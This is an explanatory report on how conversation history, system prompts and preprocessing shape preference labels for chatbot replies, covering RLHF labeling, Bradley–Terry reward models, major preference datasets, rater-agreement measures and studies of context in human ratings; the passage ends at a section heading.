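# How conversation history and system prompts affect preference judgments of chatbot replies

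## What is a preference judgment, and what context does it depend on?

A preference judgment is a decision that one chatbot reply to a user is better than another. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, reads two replies and picks one or calls a tie. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers train chatbots on these labels using a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and operators of public leaderboards use the same kind of label to rank finished chatbots.

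Preference judgments are useful because much of what people ask a chatbot for can't be checked against an answer key. Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. But Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook, that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The quality of a reply depends on its context, though. The same sentence can be a fine answer in one conversation and useless in another, perhaps because of a remark the user made ten minutes earlier or a developer instruction the user never saw. Raters who see neither will still prefer one reply over another.

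### How a label comes about

In the simplest setup, a person chatting with a model gets two replies to their latest message and clicks on the better one. Lambert describes several variants. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. In early work on its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option and so forces a choice. Before training, developers commonly reduce each label to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply, which discards the finer grades. Raters usually judge only the reply to the final message, but some projects collect a label at every reply and continue the conversation from the chosen one.

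Labeling a reply "chosen" means only that it was judged better than the alternative on the screen, so both replies may be right or both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the confident answer is false. It treats this as a weakness of the whole method.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers hand much of the work to model judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this practice. The judge received a question and two answers, then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers also had the judge score single answers, and tried giving it a reference solution to grade against. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments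 when there are many chatbots to compare, but they expected those scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts would if the judge model changed.

### Who speaks in a chat transcript

A chatbot receives the conversation as one long text, in which software labels each message with a role that shows its source. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists the basic roles: "system" for background instructions such as a persona, "user" for the human's messages, and "assistant" for the model's. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The conversation history is every user and assistant message before the reply being judged.

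OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes more types of messages. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages come from whoever built the application, and "tool" messages contain the output of programs. This report uses "system prompt" for both system and developer messages. OpenAI reorganized the *Model Spec* in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

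OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know system or developer messages exist, so someone who votes on replies in their own chat may well be judging without the system prompt. Users can also have context that the chatbot lacked. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

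### An example: the cooking assistant

In an invented example, the developer of a cooking app gives its assistant the system prompt "Answer in one sentence." In the first turn, the user mentions being vegetarian and asks whether tofu freezes well. In the second, the user asks how to store cooked rice. In the third, the user asks, "What should I make tonight?"

Reply A is "Make fried rice with bacon, or with tofu if you don't eat meat."

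Reply B is "Since you don't eat meat, make a chickpea and spinach curry. Fry an onion with curry paste, add tinned chickpeas and tomatoes, and simmer for fifteen minutes. Stir in the spinach at the end."

A rater who sees only the third message will probably pick A, because B opens with a claim about the user that nothing on the screen supports. Show the rater the earlier turns and B wins. The claim turns out to be true, the dish suits the user and comes with a recipe, while A leads with bacon for someone who has already ruled it out. Now reveal the system prompt. B runs to three sentences where the developer allowed one, and A, clumsy as it is, does offer something a vegetarian can eat. A is back on top. (The last verdict is the most open to dispute: a rater who minds the bacon very much could hold out for B.)

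The instruction "Answer in one sentence" applies only to the cooking assistant. The rater follows separate judge instructions, written by whoever runs the labeling. For human raters, these can be long. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert cites the instructions OpenAI wrote in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which contain pages of guidance on ranking replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

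A model judge can easily confuse the two sets of directions because it reads both in a single input. The input contains the judge's own directions and, as evidence, the directions another chatbot was supposed to follow. A judge that mixed them up might write its own verdict in one sentence and fail to mark B down for its length.

The two can also conflict. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. Two of the judges they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This result is a reason to tell judges to ignore length, but a rater who applied that instruction strictly to the cooking assistant would have to overlook the one thing the developer asked for, and would choose B.

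### From labels to scores

A label covers one pair of replies. To get a signal for replies that nobody has compared, developers fit a reward model, which reads a conversation and a reply and returns a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model usually links these scores to the labels. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The model has a long history in sports statistics, where each player has a positive strength and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores.

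For chatbot replies, with the context written out, the model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid s,h,x)=\sigma\big(r(s,h,x,A)-r(s,h,x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *s* is the system prompt, *x* is the user's latest message, *h* is the rest of the history, and *r* is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Papers generally combine *s*, *h* and *x* into one letter, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) does with its "context x". This simplifies the notation but obscures what the rater actually saw.

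Suppose that, given everything, a reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 77% of the time. Invented scores for all three stages of the cooking example might look like this:

| Context available | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
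| Plus the earlier turns | 0.2 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Plus the system prompt | 1.5 | 0.3 | 77% |

The training penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the reply the rater chose. With the scores in the bottom row, the penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset.

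The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same 77%. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally therefore has no effect, and a system prompt changes the prediction only if it raises one score more than the other. A's fall from 0.9 to 0.2 between the first two rows isn't meaningful, because the labels never compare a reply in one context with a reply in another. If the reward model's input leaves out the system prompt, the model has to give the same answer for the second and third rows, some average of the two.

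Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It puts all replies on a single line from worst to best, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Fang and colleagues point out that *n* items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free numbers to fit them with. For ten replies to one message, that is 45 probabilities and 9 numbers. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when real choices do not have the assumed form, the target of training is the Bradley–Terry model closest to them, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. Training therefore produces a set of scores even if no true scores exist.

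Developers can use the finished reward model to steer the chatbot's training, filter data, or pick the best of several drafts before the user sees one, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models. Other methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs themselves, making the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

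Leaderboards use the same formula to score chatbots instead of individual replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor sends a message to two anonymous chatbots, reads both replies and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Each chatbot gets a single score, so *s*, *h* and *x* drop out of the formula, and that score has to represent the chatbot's performance in every conversation. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most of the votes probably involved little or no history.

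### Agreement, consistency and being right

Researchers usually report the quality of labels as agreement. Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters label ten pairs. Both choose the first reply on seven pairs, both choose the second on one, and they disagree on the other two, so their agreement is 80%. But each rater chose the first reply eight times out of ten, and two raters who did so at random would agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

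Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here the raters agreed 80% of the time and chance would account for 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both raters had split their choices evenly, chance would account for only 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

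Kendall's tau-b measures how closely two raters' scores or rankings put the same items in the same order. It ranges from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match, and adjusts for ties. If one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 1, 2 and 2, they agree on the order of two pairs, and the second rater ties the remaining pair. Tau-b is then 2/√(3 × 2), about 0.82.

These measures compare one rater with another, but don't show whether a rater is consistent with itself. This is easy to test in a model judge by showing it the same two replies in the opposite order. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, chosen to make the test hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but they warned that "high consistency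 may not imply high accuracy". For example, a rater that always picks the longer reply would pass this test every time.

A judge can agree with human raters and still be wrong. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Yet when it judged pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Giving it a reference solution reduced that to 3. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was judging. The judges in that study are long out of date, but a high agreement rate doesn't show that a newer judge is correct either.

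When a reply can be checked, researchers can test a rater's judgment against the result instead of relying on another rater's opinion. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark on this principle. For instructions like "Answer without the letter u", a short program checks whether a reply complied. Factuality is less clear-cut, and a reply gets a label only when two language models independently reach the same verdict on its accuracy, with spot checks by the researchers. These labels therefore rely partly on agreement between the models as a substitute for verified accuracy.

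In the cooking example, a program can count sentences and anyone can spot bacon, but the choice between curry and fried rice is a matter of taste. If a hundred raters saw all the earlier turns but not the system prompt, they might all choose B, and choose it again a month later. The label would still be wrong for a developer who had asked for one sentence in the system prompt. Adding more raters would not help, because they would be missing the same instruction.

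## How do preference datasets record a conversation?

A preference dataset stores labels together with the text they apply to. The format is simple when a user asks one question and gets two answers, but longer chats require more decisions. The dataset's builders must decide where the earlier assistant replies come from and, when two replies compete, usually which one stays in the conversation so that the user can continue. Projects have handled this in quite different ways, so a "chosen" reply in one dataset may come from a different kind of comparison than one in another.

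In the diagrams below, u1 is the user's first message and r1 is the assistant's reply to it. A prime mark, as in r1′, indicates a competing reply.

### A shared history and two final replies

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is an early public dataset from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers were hired to chat with language models about any task that could be done in text. At each model turn, the worker saw two replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from two different ones. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation included about four of these comparisons.

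```
u1 → r1 → u2 → r2 → u3 ─┬→ r3    chosen
                        └→ r3′   rejected
```

This is a last-turn comparison, in which the two sides share the same history and differ only in the final reply. The earlier replies, r1 and r2, each won their own comparison, so one conversation produces several records. The cooking conversation would produce three. The first would contain only the question about freezing tofu and two answers to it, and the bacon would first appear in the third.

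Workers always continued from the reply they preferred, so the histories in the helpfulness data contain only preferred replies. A reward model trained on them therefore gets few examples of the assistant recovering after giving the worse of two answers.

For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues reversed the rule. Workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, picked the *more* harmful reply and continued from it. This allowed thorough exploration of bad behavior, but the researchers came to believe that the practice had made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others continue from the more beneficial reply.

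Meta used the same basic format for its Llama models. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a message, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". The published procedure does not specify which reply then continued the chat. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared replies at every turn, and Meta then split each dialogue into one example per turn, each with the preceding dialogue attached.

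NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the same format but were built differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. To exclude text written by ChatGPT, even from the history, they kept only the users' messages and had other models write new replies between them. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered the final message. Three to five raters compared the two answers, seeing only the new history. The previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also used multi-turn conversations as context and collected labels only for the final reply.

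The earlier replies in HelpSteer3-Preference are replacements that the users never read and that nobody picked over an alternative. A user who received three tips from ChatGPT might have asked for more detail on the third. If the replacement reply offers only two tips, the follow-up makes no sense. Although no user had this conversation, the label can still be sound, because the raters saw the same exchange that the dataset stores.

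### A tree of messages

More than 13,000 volunteers wrote most of the user and assistant messages in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). One volunteer wrote an opening message, others replied as the assistant, and others continued as the user. A message could have several replies, so the messages form a tree, and any path down from the opening message can be read as a conversation.

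```
u1 ─┬→ r1    rank 1 → u2  ─┬→ r2    rank 1
    │                      └→ r2′   rank 2
    └→ r1′   rank 2 → u2′ ──→ r2″
```

Each volunteer read the conversation up to that point and dragged the competing replies into order. The project's final settings required three such rankings, which the researchers merged with Tideman's method, a voting rule. The method counts how many volunteers preferred each reply to each other reply, accepts the most lopsided results first, and skips any result that would create a cycle. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, the method first accepts "A beats C" and "B beats C", which are unanimous, and then "A beats B", which has a two-to-one majority. The merged ranking is A, B, C.

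To train a reward model, the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four replies would give six pairs. The final settings allowed only two replies per message, so each ranking gave one pair.

In this format, a volunteer could continue from the losing reply r1′ as well as from r1, so the histories include some weaker answers that HH-RLHF's helpfulness data would have left out of its histories. A drawback of having people write the replies is that the reward model learns from comparisons between human answers but then has to score a chatbot's answers. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was part of the reason reinforcement learning improved their models less than it had improved InstructGPT.

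The tree format also makes it easier to have one person write a message and another judge the replies. Lambert raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should do both, since the writer may reward a reply for agreeing with them. Separating the two jobs is awkward in a live chat, where the conversation can't continue until somebody has chosen a reply. OpenAssistant avoided the wait by collecting one message or one ranking at a time from whoever was available.

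### Two conversations and one vote

The original version of Chatbot Arena sent the visitor's messages to both models. Chiang and colleagues explain that a visitor who couldn't decide after the first replies could keep chatting and vote later. From the second turn on, each model's conversation history contained its own earlier answers.

```
     ┌→ r1  → u2 → r2     model A ─┐
u1 ──┤                             ├→ one vote
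     └→ r1′ → u2 → r2′    model B ─┘
```

In a whole-conversation comparison, the two sides differ in several turns, and both first replies are kept, whichever one the user prefers. The first public dataset, which Arena describes as 33,000 cleaned conversations from April to June 2023, stores the names of both models, the full text of both conversations and the user's vote. It has no separate vote for each turn, so one vote may combine the user's opinions of several replies.

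The website changed its format as well as its name, which became LMArena and later Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of about 140,000 conversations in July 2025 and describes the interface that the site officially launched that May. After a vote, the site reveals the two models' names. If the visitor asks a follow-up question, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning reply as context.

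```
vote 1:   u1 ─┬→ r1    model A, wins
              └→ r1′   model B

vote 2:   u1 → r1 → u2 ─┬→ r2    model C
                        └→ r2′   model D
```

After a tie or a vote of "both are bad", there is no winning reply to pass on, so each new model gets the previous reply from its own side of the screen. The visitor can still exchange several messages with one pair of models before voting, as in the old format.

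By the later votes of a session, the history may contain replies from many models. The longest session in the release has 118 votes, though around 70% of votes are the first in their session. According to LMArena, the fields for the two competing conversations cover only the current vote, while a separate field called "full_conversation" also includes everything from earlier votes. A developer who loads only the two competing conversations will lose the earlier history for nearly a third of the votes.

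This appears to be the latest public release of text votes. Arena's research posts from November 2025 to October 2026 include a dataset of past leaderboards, but no newer collection of individual text conversations.

### Signals from everyday use

Companies that run chatbots can also collect labels without setting up a comparison task. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) uses logs from a widely used AI assistant in China and draws on three kinds of feedback.

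```
side by side:   history ─┬→ r    user picks this one
                         └→ r′

regenerated:    history ─┬→ r    first attempt
                         └→ r′   second attempt, assumed better

rating:         history ──→ r    liked or disliked
```

The earlier assistant replies come from the product itself. Choosing between two replies side by side works much as it does in HH-RLHF, except that the user has a real purpose and isn't being paid to compare replies. Regenerated replies are harder to interpret. The researchers assumed that the later reply satisfied the user better, which is plausible on average, but people also regenerate replies out of curiosity, and the second attempt can be worse. A like or dislike applies to a single reply, so it becomes a preference label in the sense used here only when someone pairs that reply with another reply to the same message.

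Hong and colleagues tested how well models trained on each signal predicted users' choices in 800 pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model reached 61.4% accuracy when trained on side-by-side choices and 59.5% when trained on regenerated replies. A model trained on likes and dislikes reached 52.8%, but it was probably at a disadvantage because the test pairs came from side-by-side choices and regenerations. The type of model mattered more than the signal, since a model that took both replies as input together reached 76.9% using the regeneration data.

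Ten hired annotators attempted the same task and picked the user's preferred reply 82.7% of the time on average. This suggests that outsiders who read a stored conversation can usually work out which reply the user preferred. Reviewers had already checked these pairs, so raw logs would probably be harder to judge.

### How much history the datasets contain

The table compares the published figures. "Not reported" applies to the description of the dataset or the statistics published with it.

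| Dataset | Size | Turns | Share with no earlier turns | System prompt: stored and shown to raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 166,000 pairs | average 2.3 or 3.0, depending on the source | not reported | none described |
| OpenAssistant | 10,968 complete trees; number of pairs not reported | maximum tree depth 5 in the final settings | not reported | no; messages have only user and assistant roles |
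| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | average 2.8 in the context | not reported | not reported |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | average 3.5 in the context | not reported | not reported |
| Arena, July 2025 | about 140,000 votes | average not reported | about 82% of first votes | no field listed; display to raters not reported |
| Llama 2 (Meta's own data) | 1,418,091 pairs | average 3.9 | not reported | not reported with the counts |
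| Llama 3 | number of pairs not reported | average 3.8 | not reported | not reported with the counts |
| UXBench Pro | 1,000 conversations, plus the 800 test pairs | average 4.7 before the latest message, median 2 | 36.8% of the conversations | not reported |

The blanks in the last column make it hard to study system prompts, because researchers can't tell whether raters judged replies against a developer's instructions or never knew of any. Some developers write synthetic data to fill this gap.

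Published statistics for HH-RLHF differ. *Llama 2* reports 166,000 pairs with an average of 3.0 turns, while Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations with an average of 2.3 turns. Their total is about twice as large, presumably because they counted the chosen and rejected versions of each conversation separately, but that wouldn't explain the difference in average turns.

"Average turns" can mean the average length of the original dialogues or of the examples made from them. If a developer splits a four-turn dialogue into four examples, they contain one, two, three and four turns. These examples average 2.5 turns, and a quarter of them have no history.

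Averages can also misrepresent the typical conversation. UXBench Pro conversations average 4.7 earlier turns, but half have two or fewer. HelpSteer3-Preference probably has a similar skew, because its standard deviation (4.1 turns) is larger than its average. In the Llama 3 data, the average varies widely by category: 4.1 turns for general English, 3.2 for coding, 1.8 for multilingual chats and 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. General English makes up 82% of the comparisons, so the overall average of 3.8 mostly reflects that category.

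For the Arena release, the 82% figure covers only the first vote in each session under the new interface. Later votes have history by definition. If around 70% of votes are first votes and 82% of those involve a single message, somewhat under 60% of all votes are on replies with no conversation history.

When preference data includes earlier dialogue, that dialogue makes up most of the text. The average Llama 3 example has 1,042 tokens (words or pieces of words). The latest user message apparently accounts for about 45 of them and the reply for 284, which leaves roughly 700 tokens, or two thirds of the example, for earlier dialogue. The proportion is about the same in the Llama 2 figures. A developer who wants to shorten the training data can therefore remove the most text by cutting the history.

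### What preprocessing removes

After a rater judges the replies, developers usually change the record of the conversation several times before using it to train a reward model. They have good reasons, but each change can separate the rater's label from the text that explains it.

Lambert describes the common practice of unrolling a long conversation into many training examples, and warns that doing this carelessly can bias the data. One forty-turn chat could supply forty examples, all with the same user and much of the same text, while a one-question chat supplies only one. Developers then join each example's messages into one text. Kilcher and colleagues did this by taking one path through a conversation tree and adding markers to show who was speaking. The resulting text omits the competing branches and any sign that a reply earlier in the path had ranked last.

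Published datasets also use different layouts, so software has to convert them. PyTorch's documentation for torchtune, a training library, describes a loader for a version of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data already processed into a standard format. A developer who uses it is at least two processing steps away from what the crowdworker saw. If a conversion program identifies speakers by searching the text for their names, an old chat transcript that a user pasted into a message could be recorded as several extra turns in the conversation.

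A developer can enforce a length limit by discarding long conversations or by cutting text out of them, but the timing matters more than the method. Wang and colleagues limited the context to 2,000 words and collected labels on the version they stored. Their dataset is of little use for studying very long chats, but its readers see the same text its raters saw. If a developer shortens conversations after labeling, the rater may have relied on a message that is no longer there. Cutting from the end would remove the replies being compared, so the natural place to cut is the beginning, where users are also likely to explain who they are and what they need.

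If a dataset has only user and assistant roles, anyone converting a conversation into its format has to delete the system prompt or attach it to a user message. Attaching it makes a developer's instruction look like a request from the user.

Developers sometimes remove an instruction from a stored conversation on purpose. Meta found that early versions of its Llama 2 chatbot tended to forget an instruction, such as one to play a character, after a few turns. To create better examples, Meta added the instruction to every user message and sampled replies. It then kept the instruction only in the first message for training, so that the model would learn to keep following an instruction it had seen once. Because the earlier assistant messages no longer matched the shortened instructions, Meta did not train the chatbot to imitate them. These examples were not preference labels, but they show that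 a stored prompt may differ from the one that produced the reply.

A prompt can still affect a model's replies after its text is removed. Many of the replies in HH-RLHF came from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave roughly as if its prompt contained a set of helpful, honest and harmless sample dialogues, but the recorded conversations don't include those dialogues.

Lambert gives an example of a label that depends on an instruction. A developer can create a preference pair by asking a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the requirement that each sentence start with "g". The poem that meets the requirement becomes the chosen reply. It is also the better poem in this example, but the stored prompt still has to include the requirement. Otherwise the label would reward starting every sentence with "g" when nobody had asked for it.

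To protect privacy, Hong and colleagues had a small language model rewrite every user query in UXBench Pro while preserving its intent. The users, however, had given feedback on answers to their original wording.

Wang and colleagues filtered the labels instead. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and if even those were too far apart, they discarded the pair. The remaining ratings have a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but it is high partly because the filter removed disagreement. The researchers gave two possible reasons for a wide split: the question was too subjective, or some raters had missed something important. The second reason is a concern in long conversations. If three out of five raters overlook the user's remark about being vegetarian, the filter keeps their ratings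 and discards those of the two who noticed it.

In the cooking assistant example, these losses can leave the training data with a label but not the reason for it. Suppose a rater sees the whole conversation but not the system prompt, and chooses reply B, the chickpea curry, because the user is vegetarian. The developer then cuts the first turn, where the user said so, to save space. This leaves a question about storing cooked rice, a question about what to make tonight, and a label in favor of B. In a second case, the rater also sees the system prompt's instruction, "Answer in one sentence", and chooses A, but converting the data drops the system prompt.

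The invented scores from the earlier example give a rough idea of how much is lost when a dataset leaves out context. They assume a reward model that already predicts raters' choices sensibly in each context. For the shortened history, the table uses the scores for the latest message alone, because the question about rice hardly helps to choose between the replies.

| What the record contains | Label | Can a reader see why? | Training penalty |
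|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier turns | B | Yes, the user doesn't eat meat | 0.29 |
| First turn missing | B | No | 1.17 |
| All earlier turns and the system prompt | A | Yes, B is too long | 0.26 |
| All earlier turns, system prompt missing | A | No | 1.39 |

Removing the first turn makes the penalty about four times as large, although the label is as good as before. Training then has to reduce the penalty by raising B's score in a conversation that gives no reason to think the user avoids meat. One such record would have little effect, but from thousands of them the reward model could learn to reward confident claims about the user, or simply longer replies, since both patterns would fit these records equally well.

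Omitting the system prompt has the opposite effect. The record shows a vegetarian asking for dinner ideas and a rater preferring the reply that leads with bacon. Training on it lowers the score of reply B, which made good use of the history. If a developer suspected a mistake and sent the record to a second rater, that rater would probably prefer B, and the developer might then change a correct label.

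## How does seeing more of a conversation change human ratings?

Long chats take time to read, so researchers often show raters only the last few messages. Context can therefore be missing when a rater judges a reply, as well as lost from the dataset afterward. The most direct test of how a shortened history affects ratings used conversations in which one person recommends movies to another.

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took replies from 40 conversations in ReDial, a public collection of more than 11,000 dialogues. The researchers call these replies "system responses", although people wrote both sides of the conversations. Human raters judged the same replies with no earlier messages, with three, or with seven, which the researchers treated as the full history.

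Raters answered one of two questions. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended movie fit the user's request, yes or no. For usefulness, they rated the reply as very, somewhat or not useful. Only the usefulness raters saw the user's next message, which showed the user's reaction. Three crowdworkers judged each reply on each question in each condition.

### No history, some history, all of it

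The table gives agreement between raters, as Cohen's kappa and Kendall's tau.

| Earlier messages shown | Relevance: kappa | Relevance: tau | Usefulness: kappa | Usefulness: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Seven | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Raters who saw no history also gave more favorable ratings on both questions. Siro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of evidence against the reply. If a user asks for something similar to their first request, a rater who can't see that request has no grounds for marking the recommendation down and apparently gives it the benefit of the doubt.

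The same explanation fits the rising agreement on relevance. ReDial users tend to state their tastes early in the conversation, so all three raters are more likely to know what the user asked for when they can read further back.

Usefulness raters needed the history less because the user's next message, such as "I've already seen that," often made clear whether a recommendation was useful. Showing raters three earlier messages raised agreement slightly, but showing them seven lowered it. The researchers attribute the drop to cases where the history conflicted with the user's reaction. In their example, the recommender repeats a movie that has already come up, perhaps one the user has watched, and the user then says they will watch it. Raters who see only the reaction will probably call the reply useful, but those who have read everything will disagree about whether a repeated suggestion still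 counts as useful if the user seems happy with it.

This is plausible, but the drop could also be chance. The researchers found that every kappa differed significantly from zero, but this doesn't show that the kappas differ from one another. If two raters agree on 80% of 40 replies and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.13. Having three raters reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but chance could still easily produce a fall from 0.68 to 0.56. The rise for relevance is larger and steadier, though it comes from the same 40 conversations.

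For relevance, the labels raters gave with no history matched those given with full history on about 61% of replies, not far above the 50% expected from choosing between two labels at random. For usefulness, they matched on only about 15%, well below the 33% expected from choosing among three labels at random. The usefulness labels must therefore have shifted systematically, presumably toward less favorable ones. Yet raters within each condition agreed with each other reasonably well on usefulness, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. At most one of the two sets of usefulness labels can be mostly right, and agreement among raters doesn't show which. The researchers couldn't tell either, because they had no ratings from the original users.

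### The user's next message

In a companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested the effect of the user's reaction alone. Crowdworkers scored 100 ReDial replies from 0 to 100, with or without the user's next message. Seeing that message lowered the median usefulness score from 70 to 56 and the median relevance score from 71 to 65. Rater agreement (kappa) on relevance fell from 0.70 to 0.57, perhaps partly because some raters gave high relevance scores to off-topic movies that the user had accepted. Agreement on usefulness changed little, from 0.59 to 0.56.

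The usefulness scores did come closer to two experts' ratings of how satisfied the user was. The rank correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66, so raters agreed slightly less with each other while agreeing more with the experts. (If the experts also read the reaction, some of that improvement was built in.)

Siro and colleagues also concluded that the reaction helped raters agree on replies that had divided them. Of the roughly 50 replies whose usefulness scores varied most, 22 moved into the half with less variation once raters saw the reaction. This is weak evidence, because about 25 would have moved by chance if the researchers split each condition at its own median.

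Relevance raters in this study reached a kappa of 0.70 with no history, compared with 0.53 in the 40-conversation study. The researchers had deliberately picked user messages that contained an explicit request or preference. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different rating scales, but it suggests that raters need the history mainly when the latest message leaves the request unclear, as in "What should I make tonight?"

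People who compare two candidate replies rarely see the user's reaction to either. Even if the conversation continues from one reply, the user's response reveals little about the other. The relevance results, including the odd dip with full history, are therefore a better guide to preference labels than the usefulness results.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Siro and colleagues then tried to spare raters the reading. They went back to the 40 conversations, removed the history, and gave raters one of three substitutes:

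- the user's first request, which software found by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me"
- a statement of what the user wanted, written by GPT-4
- a GPT-4 summary of the conversation, meant to be no more than about half its length

| Shown with the reply | Relevance: kappa | Usefulness: kappa | Relevance labels that match full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 | 60.7% |
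| First request | 0.75 | 0.71 | 69.5% |
| Model-written statement | 0.51 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| Summary | 0.60 | 0.63 | 61.5% |
| Full history | 0.70 | 0.56 | |

Copying out one message from the user worked best. Raters who got GPT-4's statement agreed less than raters who got nothing. The summary slightly improved agreement on relevance but hardly brought the labels closer to those from the full history.

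For usefulness, the researchers used the three-message condition as their reference because it had produced the highest agreement. With the summary, 53.0% of labels matched the reference, compared with 47.3% with the first request and 43.2% with the model-written statement. The researchers suspect that raters who saw only the first request sometimes agreed on a label that wasn't the most accurate.

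In a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, Siro (2025) concludes that summaries can replace the full history with comparable agreement. This conclusion is reasonable for usefulness but overstated for relevance, where kappa was 0.60 with a summary and 0.70 with the full conversation. The original paper instead describes agreement as substantially lower with model-written context than with the full history.

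The paper and the thesis both say that the shorter context saved time, but neither gives the times. The only clue is that raters earned $0.40 per task and averaged $14 an hour, which works out to a little over 100 seconds per task across all conditions. The summaries may have saved much of that time or very little. Messages averaged only 14 words, so raters had little to read even without the summaries.

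Some raters complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. The researchers add that GPT-4 sometimes got the order of events wrong, which matters if a user asks for a comedy and then changes their mind. They required each summary to name at least two thirds of the movies in the conversation, and had to replace 15. A summary that passed could still omit two movies out of six, possibly including the one the user had just turned down.

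An accurate summary can still leave out the detail that determines which reply is better. For example, "The user asked whether tofu freezes well and how to store cooked rice" correctly describes the cooking conversation but omits that the user is vegetarian. Someone who writes the summary before seeing the candidate replies can't know which details will matter.

Showing raters the first request worked well partly because ReDial users tend to want one kind of movie throughout a conversation. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot may move from a cover letter to a tax question, and the opening message would then mislead the rater. Siro and colleagues recommend model-written context for conversations that shift like this, but ReDial could hardly test this because its users' preferences are so stable.

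### From single ratings to preferences

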